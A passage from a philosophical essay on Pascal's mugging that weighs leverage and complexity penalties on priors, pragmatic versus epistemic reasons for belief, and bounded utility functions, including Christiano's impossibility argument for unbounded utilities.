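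The critic replied that people had been raising worlds like this since the comments on the 2007 post. Hanson's argument gives almost infinite certainty if its assumptions hold, but you would also need to be almost infinitely certain of the assumptions. Suppose you give them a credence of 99.9999999999 per cent. The remaining one in a trillion goes to worlds where the count fails, and dividing a googolplex by a trillion makes no practical difference to it. So you could hold the leverage penalty as a true belief about nearly every world you think possible and still have no reason to refuse the mugger. To refuse on the strength of the penalty, your doubt about its assumptions would have to be about as small as the number of lives is large. Another commenter doubted that anyone could be that sure. What you know about how causes are connected comes from one lifetime of observation, and if that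 is too little evidence to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, it is also too little to justify such a prior.

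## The view that usefulness can justify a prior

A person who cannot be that sure of Hanson's assumptions may still want the penalty. She could hold it as a real credence and defend it on the ground that reasoners who start from it fare better than those who don't. People often defend Occam's razor in much the same way, though such a defence may sound like cheating. The complexity penalty is therefore a good case for testing what the defence can achieve.

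### Some penalty is unavoidable

Solomonoff induction uses infinitely many hypotheses, each a program, but the probabilities of rival hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1. At most ten can have a probability of a tenth or more, and at most a million can have a probability of a millionth or more. Their probabilities must therefore shrink towards zero in whatever order we list them. Since only finitely many can reach any given probability above zero, every program beyond some length must fall below it. Anyone who spreads her credence over all programs has to penalise complexity to this extent.

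She is free to choose everything else. Nothing so far requires a hypothesis's probability to halve with each bit, or a 20-bit hypothesis to be more probable than a 30-bit one. She could rank the first billion hypotheses in reverse order of length and start penalising length only after that. She could also give half her credence to one complicated hypothesis she likes and follow Occam's razor for the rest. Her probabilities would still add up to 1, and she could still learn from experience.

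The same rule gives the leverage penalty only with an extra assumption. *Pascal's mugging and Bayes*, a forum post, considers the prior probability f(N) that giving $1,000 to a stranger will save exactly N beings, and argues that f should fall steadily as N grows. If f never rises, each number from 1 to N is at least as probable as N. Those N probabilities add up to at most 1, so f(N) is at most 1/N, and it must eventually fall faster than that. This is a leverage penalty, and it doesn't require counting deciders. By Bayes's theorem, the stranger's request can multiply f(N) by at most one over the probability of hearing such a request, so it makes little difference. At a philosophy conference, where perhaps one stranger in a hundred might try it, the limit is 100. If only one person in the world had ever thought of the trick, the limit would be a few billion.

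Expected utility isn't guaranteed to be finite even if probabilities fall steadily. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* pointed out that the expected number of people in the universe is finite only if the probability of N people falls faster than 1/N². At exactly 1/N², multiplying by N leaves terms proportional to 1/N, and their sum grows without limit. At 1/N³, the expected number is about 1.4. Yudkowsky replied that a decision requires only that the expected number of people we affect be finite.

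The extra assumption is the weak point. A critic of the forum post asked whether a big business is more likely to sell for $1,000,000,000 or for $945,234,567. The post's author replied by asking which figure it is more likely to be *worth*. People round prices, so the round figure gets the probability of all the figures near it, but the number of beings really tortured in a universe should look random. A round number would then suggest that the stranger made it up. The critic answered that someone who had built a machine for simulating people could enter 3↑↑↑↑3 as easily as say it. Each step in the story of how he came to build it is improbable, but their combined probability is still far greater than one in 3↑↑↑↑3. The critic's argument is stronger, so the prior can keep its spikes at huge numbers with short descriptions.

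Another commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* suspected that these spikes depend on our notation. Knuth's arrows are not a basic operation of arithmetic, and somebody could instead start from 12,345,346,437,682,315,436 and declare that number simple. Others replied that for any two languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions differ by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The order of choice matters, because if you pick the number first, you can always invent a language in which the command "do_it" prints it. One participant thought there were perhaps a million reasonable languages at most, and that choosing among them first would solve the problem. A language that made a googolplex complex enough to offset a googolplex of lives would be unusable, because its translator would need about 3.3 googol bits.

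### A limit on how much you can lose

The usual defence of the complexity penalty is a theorem about prediction. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability to each observation before it arrives. Her log loss is the negative of her logarithmic score, measured in bits, so she loses one bit if she gave probability 1/2 to what happened and ten bits if she gave it 1/1,024. The probabilities of successive observations multiply, so their losses add. Her total loss is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability she gave to the whole sequence.

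A Solomonoff forecaster averages the forecasts of all hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Let μ be the process that really generates the data, let K be its complexity in bits, and let M(x) be the probability that the forecaster gives to a sequence x. M(x) is a sum with one term for each hypothesis, and the term for the true process is 2^−K × μ(x). None of the other terms is negative, so

M(x) ≥ 2^−K × μ(x).

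Taking the logarithm of one over each side gives

log₂(1/M(x)) ≤ log₂(1/μ(x)) + K.

The left side is the forecaster's total loss. The first term on the right is the loss of someone who knew the true process from the start. The forecaster's loss is therefore at most K bits greater, however long the data continue. If the true process takes 100 bits to specify, she loses at most 100 bits more, which over a trillion observations averages at most a ten-billionth of a bit each.

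Other measures of error give similar results. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents Solomonoff's own theorem, which concerns the squared differences between the forecaster's probabilities and the true ones. Their expected total is less than K × ln 2 plus a constant, or about 69 plus the constant in the 100-bit case. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that the total squared error is never more than ln 2 times the total expected log error. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* explains that K also limits the number of mistaken predictions if the true process involves no chance. A finite total means that the errors must eventually become small, but it doesn't show when.

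*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the squared-error theorem as the key result justifying the method for long sequences of low complexity. This justification rests on usefulness and doesn't require first showing that the world is probably simple, because the theorem holds whichever computable process is the true one.

However, the derivation works for any prior. If a forecaster gives the true process a weight of w, she loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than someone who knew the process, whatever her reason for choosing w. The person who ranked the first billion hypotheses backwards has a guarantee of this kind too. No prior can provide a good guarantee for every hypothesis. At most 2^k hypotheses can have a weight of 2^−k or more, so at most 1,024 can have a guarantee of ten bits or better. Under the complexity penalty, simple processes get the best guarantees and complicated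 ones get poor ones. This is useful if the world is simple, but the theorem was meant to make that assumption unnecessary.

A better argument compares the forecaster with her rivals instead of with the truth. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the inequality in a form that applies to any forecasting program. If a rival uses a program of 500 bits, the Solomonoff forecaster falls at most about 500 bits behind him on any sequence. Someone who considers only a billion hypotheses can't promise this, since her rival may know of a pattern that she has left out. The comparison doesn't require Solomonoff's assumption that the world follows a computable process, which *The New AI* describes as "apparently harmless".

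Even this doesn't single out one prior. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the universal machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. If translating between two machines takes 1,000 bits, switching machines adds at most 1,000 bits to the total loss, which hardly matters over a long enough run. But the switch can change the prior of a single hypothesis by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* also proves that some other weightings have the same optimality properties without being Solomonoff priors on any universal machine. Usefulness for prediction therefore supports a large family of priors. Someone who adopts one of them for this reason has a good policy for learning, but this gives her no reason to think that any particular hypothesis has exactly the probability her machine assigns to it.

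### Priors that nobody believes

Statisticians are used to working with priors they don't believe. If you step on a scale whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 kg, a statistician might represent your weight before the reading by a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10,000 kg. Nobody believes this prior, since it gives you a 50 per cent chance of having a negative weight. But it is convenient, and it does no harm because if the scale reads 70 kg, the prior lowers the estimate by only about seven millionths of a gram.

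The choice matters more when there is less data. Suppose a baseball player has 15 hits in his first 45 attempts, an average of 0.333, and you want to predict his average for the season. Players' averages cluster around 0.245, with a standard deviation of perhaps 0.0375. A prior with that shape gives an estimate of about 0.268, and a manager who ignored it would probably do worse. Many statisticians who happily use an implausible prior for the scale would object to one here. Others insist that a prior is just another modelling assumption, like bell-curved errors, and that it can come from convention or from a wish for stable results. They test a prior by working out what it implies about things they already know, so one that makes it nearly certain that a man weighs more than five tonnes fails.

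The mugging resembles an extreme version of the baseball case. No evidence a human could ever receive would outweigh a prior of one in a googolplex, so someone who adopts such a prior can't excuse it as a convenience that the data will soon correct. The other test doesn't help much either, because we have no background knowledge about how many people live outside our universe.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen offered a way to use such assumptions without believing them. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he argued that simplicity is a pragmatic virtue. It can be a reason to accept a theory, which for him means working with it and believing that it is right about whatever we can observe, but it is no reason to think the theory is true. Solomonoff's guarantee fits this description well, because it concerns only the next observation. If two programs will always produce the same observations,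 the guarantee gives us no reason to prefer either, even if one describes real galaxies and the other describes galaxies painted on a backdrop. The stranger's googolplex of people live where you will never see them, so a forecaster who believes in them may predict everything she sees as well as one who doesn't.

### Convergence as a reason for belief

Usefulness for prediction therefore can't support the leverage penalty in the case that prompted it. Yudkowsky appealed to a different kind of usefulness. In a dialogue in *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger asks him whether he really assigns the story a probability of about one in 3↑↑↑3. He answers that this "probably has to follow", since he is not handing over the five dollars, and adds that his expected utilities can converge only if he assigns a probability that low. He reasons backwards from the choice that seems sane to the credence that would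 produce it. He thought convergence made some such penalty necessary, but he didn't justify the penalty by convergence alone, since he also thought Hanson's rationale was the best he had heard.

The online essay *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* uses the same kind of reasoning to decide how large the penalty should be. The mugger can always win by promising more unless the probability shrinks at least as fast as the promised reward grows. To choose between an equal rate and a faster one, the essay imagines a mugger who splits his request for $20 into 2,000 requests for a penny, each with a proportionally smaller reward. Under the faster rate, an agent might refuse the large deal but accept all the small ones, which add up to the same deal. The essay recommends the equal rate on the ground that it avoids this inconsistency.

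An agent whose prior falls in proportion to the promised reward can still be exploited. Suppose she thinks the chance of receiving X dollars is 1/X, so that every promise is worth one dollar to her. She won't pay $20 for one promise, but she will pay a penny for each of 2,000 promises, which adds up to $20. Yudkowsky described a similar bargain in *Pascal's Muggle*. His reasoner declines to spend five dollars on a 1/3↑↑↑3 chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 people, because other charities do better. He then offers a penny to save one five-hundredth as many people, decides that this is 500 times as probable, and leaves satisfied. This was one of Yudkowsky's reasons for adding the complexity penalty.

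A more general version of the argument is called "dogmatism", usually by people who reject it. Its defenders start from expected utility theory and the ethical claim that helping 2N people is worth twice as much as helping N. Together these premises allow acts with infinite expected utility, which an agent can't compare in any practical way. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas proved a trilemma showing that the known alternatives have ugly consequences of their own. So the defenders adjust the prior instead, making a hypothesis less probable at least in proportion to the utility at stake and giving zero probability to having an infinite effect. They will make good decisions if the world resembles this prior, and they think we were doomed anyway if it doesn't.

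This permits ordinary long shots. In a close election with N voters, one vote might have a 1/N chance of deciding a result that affects about N people, and a dogmatist can still think it worth casting. But she rejects the argument that the probability of some enormous outcome can't be very small because nobody can rule it out.

Defenders of this view admit it seems backwards, since we ought to form our beliefs first and then decide what to do. But they think our trust in induction has no better foundation. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If you began by treating all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 tosses as equally probable, the chance of heads on the next toss is still one half, because the two sequences that remain had the same prior. To learn anything, you have to favour some sequences in advance. Justifying this by pointing to past success would be using induction to defend induction.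 The best defence seems to be that we need learning to be possible, and that if the world has no simple patterns, no other method would have worked either.

The two arguments share the weakness that neither singles out one prior. Many priors make learning possible, including one that follows Occam's razor everywhere except for a single favourite hypothesis, and many priors keep expected utilities finite. But the claim that someone with the wrong prior was doomed anyway is much more plausible for induction than for expected utility. If the world has no patterns, a person who assumed that it has some loses nothing by her mistake. If the stranger can really save a googolplex lives, a dogmatist who refuses to pay him loses all of them, while a more credulous neighbour with five dollars would have saved them. The dogmatist can call her loss unavoidable only if nobody could make decisions without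 her prior, but agents who have bounded utility functions or follow a threshold rule can.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to reach a similar prior without arguing backwards. He suggested that you might learn from experience that the values of your actions follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. On this curve, an effect of ten units or more has a probability of less than one in 10²³, and the probabilities of larger effects fall so quickly that expected utility is finite. This argument at least has the form of an ordinary inference from evidence. But we can learn very little from everyday choices about a visitor from another universe, and someone who trusted the curve in such extreme cases would also have to dismiss rare events that do happen.

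### The wrong kind of reason

Most people who object to the convergence argument think it is the wrong kind of reason for a belief, not that it would lead to bad decisions. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* reconstructed the argument this way: we are not free to change the utility function, so utility has to be unbounded, so the expectations fail to converge, so we should change the probabilities. He replied that we are even less free to change the probabilities, because a probability distribution is "a map that should reflect the territory as well as possible". He thought we could revise a utility function when it leads to actions we don't want, because it exists to represent our preferences.

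Another participant thought the two cases were alike. A program that models the world can contain mistakes, just as a statement of someone's preferences can, and an absurd decision may result from either. This reply is useful because it treats convergence as a kind of evidence. If you were certain that refusing the mugger is right, and as certain of your utilities and of the rule that combines them with probabilities, you could infer that your credence in his story ought to be tiny. But very few people are more certain that utility is unbounded than they are of their ordinary judgements about strangers who tell such stories. For everyone else, the absurd decision shows that the credence, the utilities or the rule is wrong, but not which one.

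Philosophers discuss the general question by distinguishing epistemic reasons from practical ones. Leary (2021), in *Banks, Bosses, and Bears*, explains the distinction using attitudes other than belief. Your boss's intelligence is a reason to admire her that bears on whether she is admirable. The promotion you would get for admiring her is the other kind of reason, because it concerns only the benefits of the attitude. The same distinction applies to beliefs. If your son's fingerprints are on the murder weapon, you have an epistemic reason to believe he is the murderer. The suffering this belief would cause you is a practical reason against it, because it has no bearing on whether he did it. By this standard, convergence is a practical reason, because the fact that your sums would otherwise diverge doesn't affect how likely the man in the alley is to be honest.

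Anti-pragmatists hold that only epistemic reasons count as reasons for belief. They allow that a practical benefit can be a reason to *want* a belief, or to make yourself have it. An anti-pragmatist could therefore agree that people with a leverage penalty make better decisions, and even build a machine that has one, while denying that this is a reason to think the penalised hypotheses are improbable.

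Pragmatists disagree, and William James is the best-known of them. In his lecture "The Will to Believe" (1896), he defended letting our hopes settle a question when we have to take a stand on it, a great deal depends on it, and we can't decide it on intellectual grounds. The choice of a first prior fits this description well, since you can't avoid having one and by definition you have it before any evidence comes in. If epistemic reasons leave a choice among many priors, it is hard to see the harm in choosing among them by usefulness. This is the strongest argument for the position, but it requires that epistemic reasons leave the choice open. Someone who thinks that Hanson's count is sound, or that it is refuted, would reject that premise.

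Some recent pragmatists go further than James. According to Leary, Susanna Rinard holds that only practical reasons have real authority over what we ought to believe. Others with this view compare epistemic standards to the rules of chess, which determine which moves are good but give you no reason to make them unless you have some reason to play. Pluralists are more moderate and give authority to both practical and epistemic reasons. Some pluralists think the two can be weighed against each other to settle what you ought to believe overall, while others think they bear on separate questions and can't be compared.

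Leary also points out that even the most extreme pragmatist can remain strict about epistemic justification. Such a pragmatist can say that you ought to believe in an afterlife because it would relieve your fear of death, and also that the belief is epistemically unjustified because you have no evidence for it. Similarly, pragmatism, if true, could show that you ought to adopt the leverage penalty without showing that the penalty is justified in the sense that concerns truth, which is what Yudkowsky was asking about.

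Leary mainly discusses a different way for practical matters to influence belief. Hannah remembers that her bank was once open on a Saturday, and she is deciding whether to skip the queue on Friday and come back the next day. In one version of the case, little depends on this. In the other, she will lose her house if the bank is closed. Her evidence is the same in both, but some philosophers say that she knows the bank will be open in the first version and not in the second, because higher stakes raise the amount of evidence that knowledge requires. Leary thinks the stakes only give Hannah a practical reason not to settle the question yet. On either view, the case gives little support to a leverage penalty, because expected utility is calculated from credences, and higher stakes don't change Hannah's credence that the bank will be open.

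Some dogmatists answer the objection by denying that a credence is a degree of confidence. They follow the statistician Leonard Savage, who derived probabilities from choices. On this view, to say that rain is more probable than snow is to say that you would rather have a prize that depends on rain than the same prize depending on snow. Giving the mugger's story a probability of zero then describes how you will treat it, and doesn't commit you to being certain that it is false. This answers the complaint about believing things for bad reasons, but only by giving up the claim that the penalty is a belief in the ordinary sense. It also makes it hard to explain how anyone could consult her probabilities in order to decide. Savage's followers reply that his axioms still require her to update by Bayes's theorem and leave only the starting point free.

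### Whose usefulness?

A pragmatist might say that the complexity penalty is in no better position, because it too is justified by its usefulness, and accurate prediction matters only to those who want it. But nearly everyone wants accurate predictions, whatever else they want. Solomonoff's inequality contains no utility function, so a doctor and a poisoner with the same evidence get the same guarantee from the same prior, and both can use the predictions.

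The usefulness of the leverage penalty varies from person to person. Suppose Ruth and Omar have the same evidence about the stranger. Ruth thinks that every additional life saved is worth as much as the last, while Omar thinks that no outcome can be more than a million times as good as saving one life. Omar's expected utilities converge without a leverage penalty, so the convergence argument gives him no reason to adopt one. By the same argument, Ruth should regard the stranger's story as a googolplex times less probable than she otherwise would. If Omar persuades her that he is right about value, she loses her reason for the penalty, and the stranger should suddenly seem far more credible to her even though she has learned nothing about him.

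The required size of the penalty also depends on the reasoner's values. If the value of saving N lives were proportional to the number of digits in N, saving a googolplex of lives would be worth about a googol units, and an ordinary complexity penalty of 332 bits would offset that. If value grew with the square of N, even a penalty of one in a googolplex would be far too small. An adviser who calculated probabilities this way would have to ask about each client's values before telling them how likely anything was.

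A thoroughgoing pragmatist can accept all of this, since she already thinks that belief in an afterlife may be right for anxious people and wrong for calm ones. But it makes calculating expected utility pointless in Ruth's case. The calculation is supposed to work out what to do by combining a view about what is likely with a view about what is good. If Ruth chose her credence so that the answer would be "keep the five dollars", she learns nothing by getting that answer.

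The leverage penalty may also make Ruth's predictions worse. Suppose the true laws of physics take 1,000 bits to specify and let people on Earth affect 10⁸⁰ others. If the penalty falls on the physics, and not only on her beliefs about her own place in the world, it adds about 266 bits to the most she could lose before she learns those laws, which is tolerable. If the laws would let her affect a googolplex of people, it adds about 3.3 googol bits. Solomonoff's guarantee would still hold, but it would be worthless to her because that is more data than anyone will ever receive.

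The complexity penalty's guarantee becomes less useful once stakes have no limit. *The New AI* reports a theorem for the case in which each prediction can lose at most one unit. If another predictor loses a total of L units, the Solomonoff predictor's total is higher by at most the order of √L, so if the rival lost a million units, the excess would be at most in the thousands or so. The theorem depends on the one-unit limit. When a single mistake can kill a googolplex of people, a guarantee of few mistakes is not much comfort. The predictions are as good as before, but the value that Ruth attaches to being wrong has changed. The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends on her values, which is strange if the penalty is a credence but expected if it is a utility function.

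## The view that the utility function should change, and what it should match

Omar never needed a leverage penalty, because he thinks no outcome can be more than a million times as good as saving one life. Ruth could adopt the same limit. She would keep whatever credence in the stranger's story the evidence supports, and ask instead whether she really values a googolplex of lives a googolplex times as much as one. Several people in the debate preferred this to changing the prior. Others refused to consider it, because they thought nobody should change what they care about to make a sum converge.

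### "Not up for grabs"

The refusal goes back to one of Yudkowsky's early essays. The philosopher Vann McGee had argued that an agent with an unbounded utility function will accept an infinite series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Yudkowsky replied, "The utility function is not up for grabs." He wrote that he loved life without limit and that no finite number of years would be enough for him. The reply comes up again in the discussion of Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), a forum post whose theorems make this attitude hard to sustain.

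In the thread under *Pascal's Muggle*, the commenter who called probability a map said that the probability distribution was "even less up for grabs" than the utility function. When others pressed him, he explained that people didn't have to trust their current estimates, but should change them only because of considerations about how reality might be. Likewise, they should change a utility function only because of considerations about their preferences. He thought it was bad to alter a utility function ad hoc to get the right behaviour, and worse to alter expectations about reality for that purpose.

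Under this rule, Ruth may adopt a bounded utility function only if it describes what she wants better than the old one did, even if her sums don't work without a bound. Her refusal to pay can be evidence that it does, since someone who would never pay may never have valued the stranger's people as much as she supposed.

The participant who thought errors in credences and utilities were alike gave the example of an AI whose utility function is defined as whatever its designer prefers. If the AI and the designer disagree about a decision, the designer may have misjudged his own preferences, just as the AI may have more accurate beliefs about the world than he does. The participant therefore asked why preferences should be easier to debug than beliefs.

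They may not be easier to debug, but the commenter's rule still holds. Ruth can be wrong about both the stranger and her own values, and she can correct both mistakes, but in different ways. She has to investigate the stranger to find out whether he is honest, whereas she finds out how much she values a googolplex of lives by thinking about what she would choose.

### Two directions of fit

Philosophers describe this difference as one of direction of fit. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires are satisfied when the world fits them. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the contrast with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his list, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the detective has made a mistake in writing it down.

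Like the shopping list, a utility function doesn't describe the world. If Ruth gives a high utility to a world without malaria, the existence of malaria doesn't make her utility function wrong. It gives her a reason to act against malaria. But if she had a credence of 0.99 that malaria had disappeared, that credence would be inaccurate. Yudkowsky asks what state of the world the leverage penalty could correspond to, but this question doesn't arise for a bound on utility, because utilities don't have to correspond to the world.

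A utility function can still misdescribe the agent's preferences. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran says that the orthodox view of Savage and Richard Jeffrey takes preferences between uncertain acts as fundamental. If those preferences satisfy certain axioms, a utility function can represent them. On this view, Ruth values saving 2N lives twice as much as saving N, relative to saving nobody, only if she is indifferent between saving N for certain and a half chance of saving 2N. She could believe that every life matters equally and still prefer the certain rescue.

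You can test whether your utility function has an upper limit by asking whether any outcome is so good that you would give up a small benefit, such as a sandwich, for a tiny chance of it, such as one in a googol. Your utility function is unbounded if there is such an outcome for every probability, however small, and bounded otherwise. Many people who say they value lives without limit would probably keep the sandwich, though Yudkowsky's remark about loving life suggests that he might not.

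The orthodox view supports the "up for grabs" asymmetry less than it might seem to, because it derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Someone who thinks that credences should match the world therefore needs a further argument, and those who treat probabilities as partly preferences reject that argument.

A separate question is whether a utility function concerns the world or the agent's beliefs about it. Ruth wants people to survive, and merely believing that they had survived would not satisfy her. One forum participant imagined a similar choice about his sister. She could live well on Mars but never contact him again, or she could die and a chatbot with no feelings could impersonate her in cheerful weekly conversations. He would forget the choice as soon as he made it. He said he would send her to Mars without hesitation, even though the chatbot would leave him with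 happier beliefs.

A sceptic replied that the brother was still choosing between pictures in his own head, and that he was responding to the pain of imagining his sister's death much as a thermostat responds only to its sensor. The sceptic may be right about how brains produce choices, but a picture in someone's head can represent something outside it. The brother can foresee that the chatbot would make him happier for years, and he rejects it because of what would happen to his sister.

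*Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* makes a similar distinction for statistical models. An agent may value how well its model predicts certain data, or it may value features of the model itself. An agent that values the model's features can end up making the model portray a valuable world instead of making the world valuable, which the essay calls wireheading. Someone who lowers a credence to make her sums converge also changes her model for a reason unrelated to its accuracy, though she isn't trying to comfort herself.

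Values may still determine which questions a map should answer. In the essay's example, a number from 1 to 8 is drawn at random. The best guess is 4.5, with an expected squared error of 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even reduces the error only to 5, while learning whether it is above or below 4.5 reduces it to 1.25. Each answer gives one bit of information, but someone who cares about the number's size has good reason to ask the second question. In the same way, Ruth's values can make it worth estimating how many people live outside our universe, but they don't determine what the estimate should be.

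### When the picture of the world changes

A utility function about the world relies on a description of the world, which the agent takes from her map. Suppose Ruth's utility function assigns numbers to arrangements of atoms, and she then learns that the stranger is telling the truth, that we live in a simulation, and that the people he can save are patterns in a computer. Her old function doesn't cover such people. She has to decide how much they matter, and she can't settle that by observing the computer.

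This complicates the rule that only considerations about preferences should change a utility function, because Ruth has had to rewrite hers after learning a fact about reality. A defender of the rule can reply that the fact only raised a new question, which she still has to answer by consulting her preferences. That seems right, but it means she can't always write down her utility function before learning about the world.

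Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, criticises the assumption that creates the difficulty, which he calls "reductive utility". On this view, each possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, a utility function gives every world a number, and a computer program could calculate that number as accurately as we like. If the agent cares about beauty, its utility function must therefore be able to detect beauty in a list of particle positions.

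He also shows that requiring the utility function to be computable rules out some simple preferences. For example, you might get 10 units of utility if you ever press a button, and −10 if you never do. A program that calculates the utility of a whole history can look for the day you press it. If you never do, the program searches forever, because no finite stretch of history shows that you won't press the button later.

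Demski sketches an alternative using a framework that Jeffrey developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It assigns utilities to events, such as "it rains tomorrow", and doesn't require complete worlds to exist. The agent only has to keep these utilities consistent as she learns more. Suppose you begin with a credence of 1/2 that you will never press the button, 1/4 that you will press it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Your expected utility is 0. After one day without pressing it, your credence that you ever will falls to 1/3 and your expected utility to about −3.3. After ten days, your expected utility is about −9.98. You can calculate these values even though no program can calculate the utility of every complete history. An agent like this would press the button immediately. Demski's own position relies more on logical induction, which lets an agent revise its expectations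 in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit with bets.

A reviewer of the essay agreed that changing pictures of the world are a real problem but thought Demski had offered only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify what language describes the events and how observations change their utilities. The reviewer also doubted that we need preferences that no program can compute.

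Jeffrey and Bolker's framework doesn't stop the mugging either. If two events can't both happen, the utility of "one or the other" must be the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities. "I pay the stranger" divides into "I pay and he is honest" and "I pay and he is lying". If Ruth assigns a googolplex units to the honest case and gives it a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the average is still a googolplex for practical purposes. She can do without complete worlds, but she still has to decide how much a googolplex of lives is worth.

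### How a bound stops the mugger

One bounded function is

u(n) = 1 − 2^(−n/N),

where n is the number of lives saved and N sets the scale. Each additional N lives closes half of the remaining distance to 1. If N is 10 billion, the function gives these values:

| Lives saved | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.00000000007 |
| 10 billion | 0.5 |
| 20 billion | 0.75 |
| 100 billion | about 0.999 |
| A googolplex | just under 1 |

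However many lives the stranger promises, his offer is worth at most 1 unit to Ruth, about 14 billion times as much as saving one life. He therefore gains nothing by raising his promise from a googolplex of lives to 3↑↑↑3. Suppose an ordinary charity can save a life for $5,000. Five dollars then saves a thousandth of a life on average, which is worth about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ units, so Ruth should refuse the stranger if her credence in his story is below about one in 14 trillion. If her credence is one in 10¹⁸, the charity is about 70,000 times better.

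The result depends on N. Someone who cares about humanity's future in space may want N to be 10⁸⁰. Five dollars to charity is then worth about 7 × 10⁻⁸⁴, and a credence of 10⁻²⁰ in the stranger is more than enough for her to pay him. But she no longer needs a leverage penalty to avoid paying. If his story takes 1,100 bits to specify, as we generously assumed at the start, its prior is about 10⁻³³¹, which is far too low to make her pay. The complexity penalty failed because the stakes could grow much faster than the penalty, and a bound on utility prevents that.

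The drawback is that the agent becomes nearly indifferent between huge outcomes. With N at 10 billion, Ruth would rather save 100 billion lives for certain than take a 99.9 per cent chance of saving a googolplex, because the expected utilities are 0.99902 and 0.999. Few people would find that choice natural. One participant in the 2013 discussion asked whether you are supposed to stop caring about all life if you discover that 3↑↑↑3 people exist, since they would exceed your maximum amount of caring.

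The reply was that a bounded function doesn't have to reach its limit, and that scaling down all the utilities you can affect by the same factor doesn't change your choices. The function above is an example. If n counts everyone who exists, rather than only the people Ruth saves, and a trillion others already exist, every benefit she can provide shrinks by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The ratios between the benefits stay the same, so she will still save two people instead of one.

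This defence has an odd consequence when Ruth doesn't know how many people exist. A life saved in a crowded world is worth 10³⁰ times less than a life saved in an empty one, so she will act as if the world were empty, even if she is a billion billion times more confident that it is crowded. She can avoid this by counting only the lives her own decision affects, but then the value of saving a life depends on who saves it, and a person who simply wants people to live may not accept that.

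A better response is to combine several scales. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* suggested a bounded function that gives some weight to achieving very large payoffs. An agent with this function wouldn't make big sacrifices for such payoffs without evidence, but could focus on them once the evidence was strong. Suppose Ruth gives a weight of 0.99 to the function above and 0.01 to another with N equal to a googolplex. Saving 100 billion lives is now worth about 0.989, and the 99.9 per cent chance of a googolplex is worth about 0.994, so she takes the chance. She still refuses a stranger whose story she gives a credence of 10⁻²⁰. She is now nearly indifferent between numbers far above a googolplex instead, where fewer people have firm intuitions.

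The commenter thought that a function like this would capture the feelings behind our judgements better than "jury-rigging the prior". One argument that it might also describe some people's actual values is based on duplicates. A human brain has something like 10¹⁰ neurons. If each were either on or off, there would be about 10 to the power of three billion possible brain states, far fewer than a googolplex. Most of the people the stranger saves would therefore be exact copies of one another, and some participants didn't think that extra copies added much. One said that if he had to kill one of two strangers and knew only that one of them had a duplicate, he would easily choose to kill that one.

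The stranger could offer to save minds much larger than ours. The commenter who made the argument from duplicates replied that he couldn't see how to describe arbitrarily large minds that he ought to care about without a lot of information. Others pointed out that a simple universe can give rise to many complex minds, and that we might gradually grow into enormous minds ourselves. These objections are strong. The argument gives a reason to limit the value of human lives like ours, but not of everything that might matter.

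Christiano's more direct intuition is that a universe twice as big is not generally twice as important, and he accepts that he therefore cares less about each life in a bigger universe. The person he was talking to found this counterintuitive. But it is the kind of reason the 2013 rule requires, because it concerns what he values rather than what would make the arithmetic work.

### What the theorems rule out

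The case for a bound rests on more than intuitions about large universes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among the four major challenges to expected utility theory. The challenge is serious for anyone who uses a complexity prior, because De Blanc's theorem shows that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded.

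A commenter on Christiano's post sketched why, using a program that tosses a coin until it lands heads, counts the tosses, k, and then searches possible outcomes until it finds one with a utility of at least 2^k. If utility has no upper limit and a program can compute it, the search always succeeds. The program is then a St Petersburg gamble, with infinite expected utility, because each k has a probability of 1/2^k and so adds at least one unit to the expectation. If the program is 1,000 bits long, a complexity prior gives it a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but an infinite expectation multiplied by that weight is still infinite.

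Christiano proved something more general, because he assumed neither a complexity prior nor a utility function. He considered only an agent's preferences between lotteries. Start with an outcome X₀ and a series of better outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on. Suppose the agent always prefers a half chance of the next outcome, with X₀ otherwise, to having the present one for certain. Now consider the lottery

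L = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + 1/16 X₄ + …

Replace each prize with a coin toss between X₀ and the next prize. The agent prefers every one of these replacements, so the new lottery should be better than L:

½(½X₀ + ½X₁) + ¼(½X₀ + ½X₂) + ⅛(½X₀ + ½X₄) + …

But when we collect the terms, X₀ has a total chance of ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½, X₁ has a chance of ¼, X₂ has a chance of ⅛, and so on. The new lottery is therefore L itself, so the agent prefers L to L, which is a contradiction.

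The proof relies on dominance, the principle that improving every part of a lottery improves the whole. Someone can avoid the proof's conclusion by denying this principle for lotteries with infinitely many parts, commonly by treating all infinitely good prospects as incomparable. Such a person would have no preference between a 1 per cent chance of playing the St Petersburg game with a 99 per cent chance of torture, and the same gamble with the percentages reversed.

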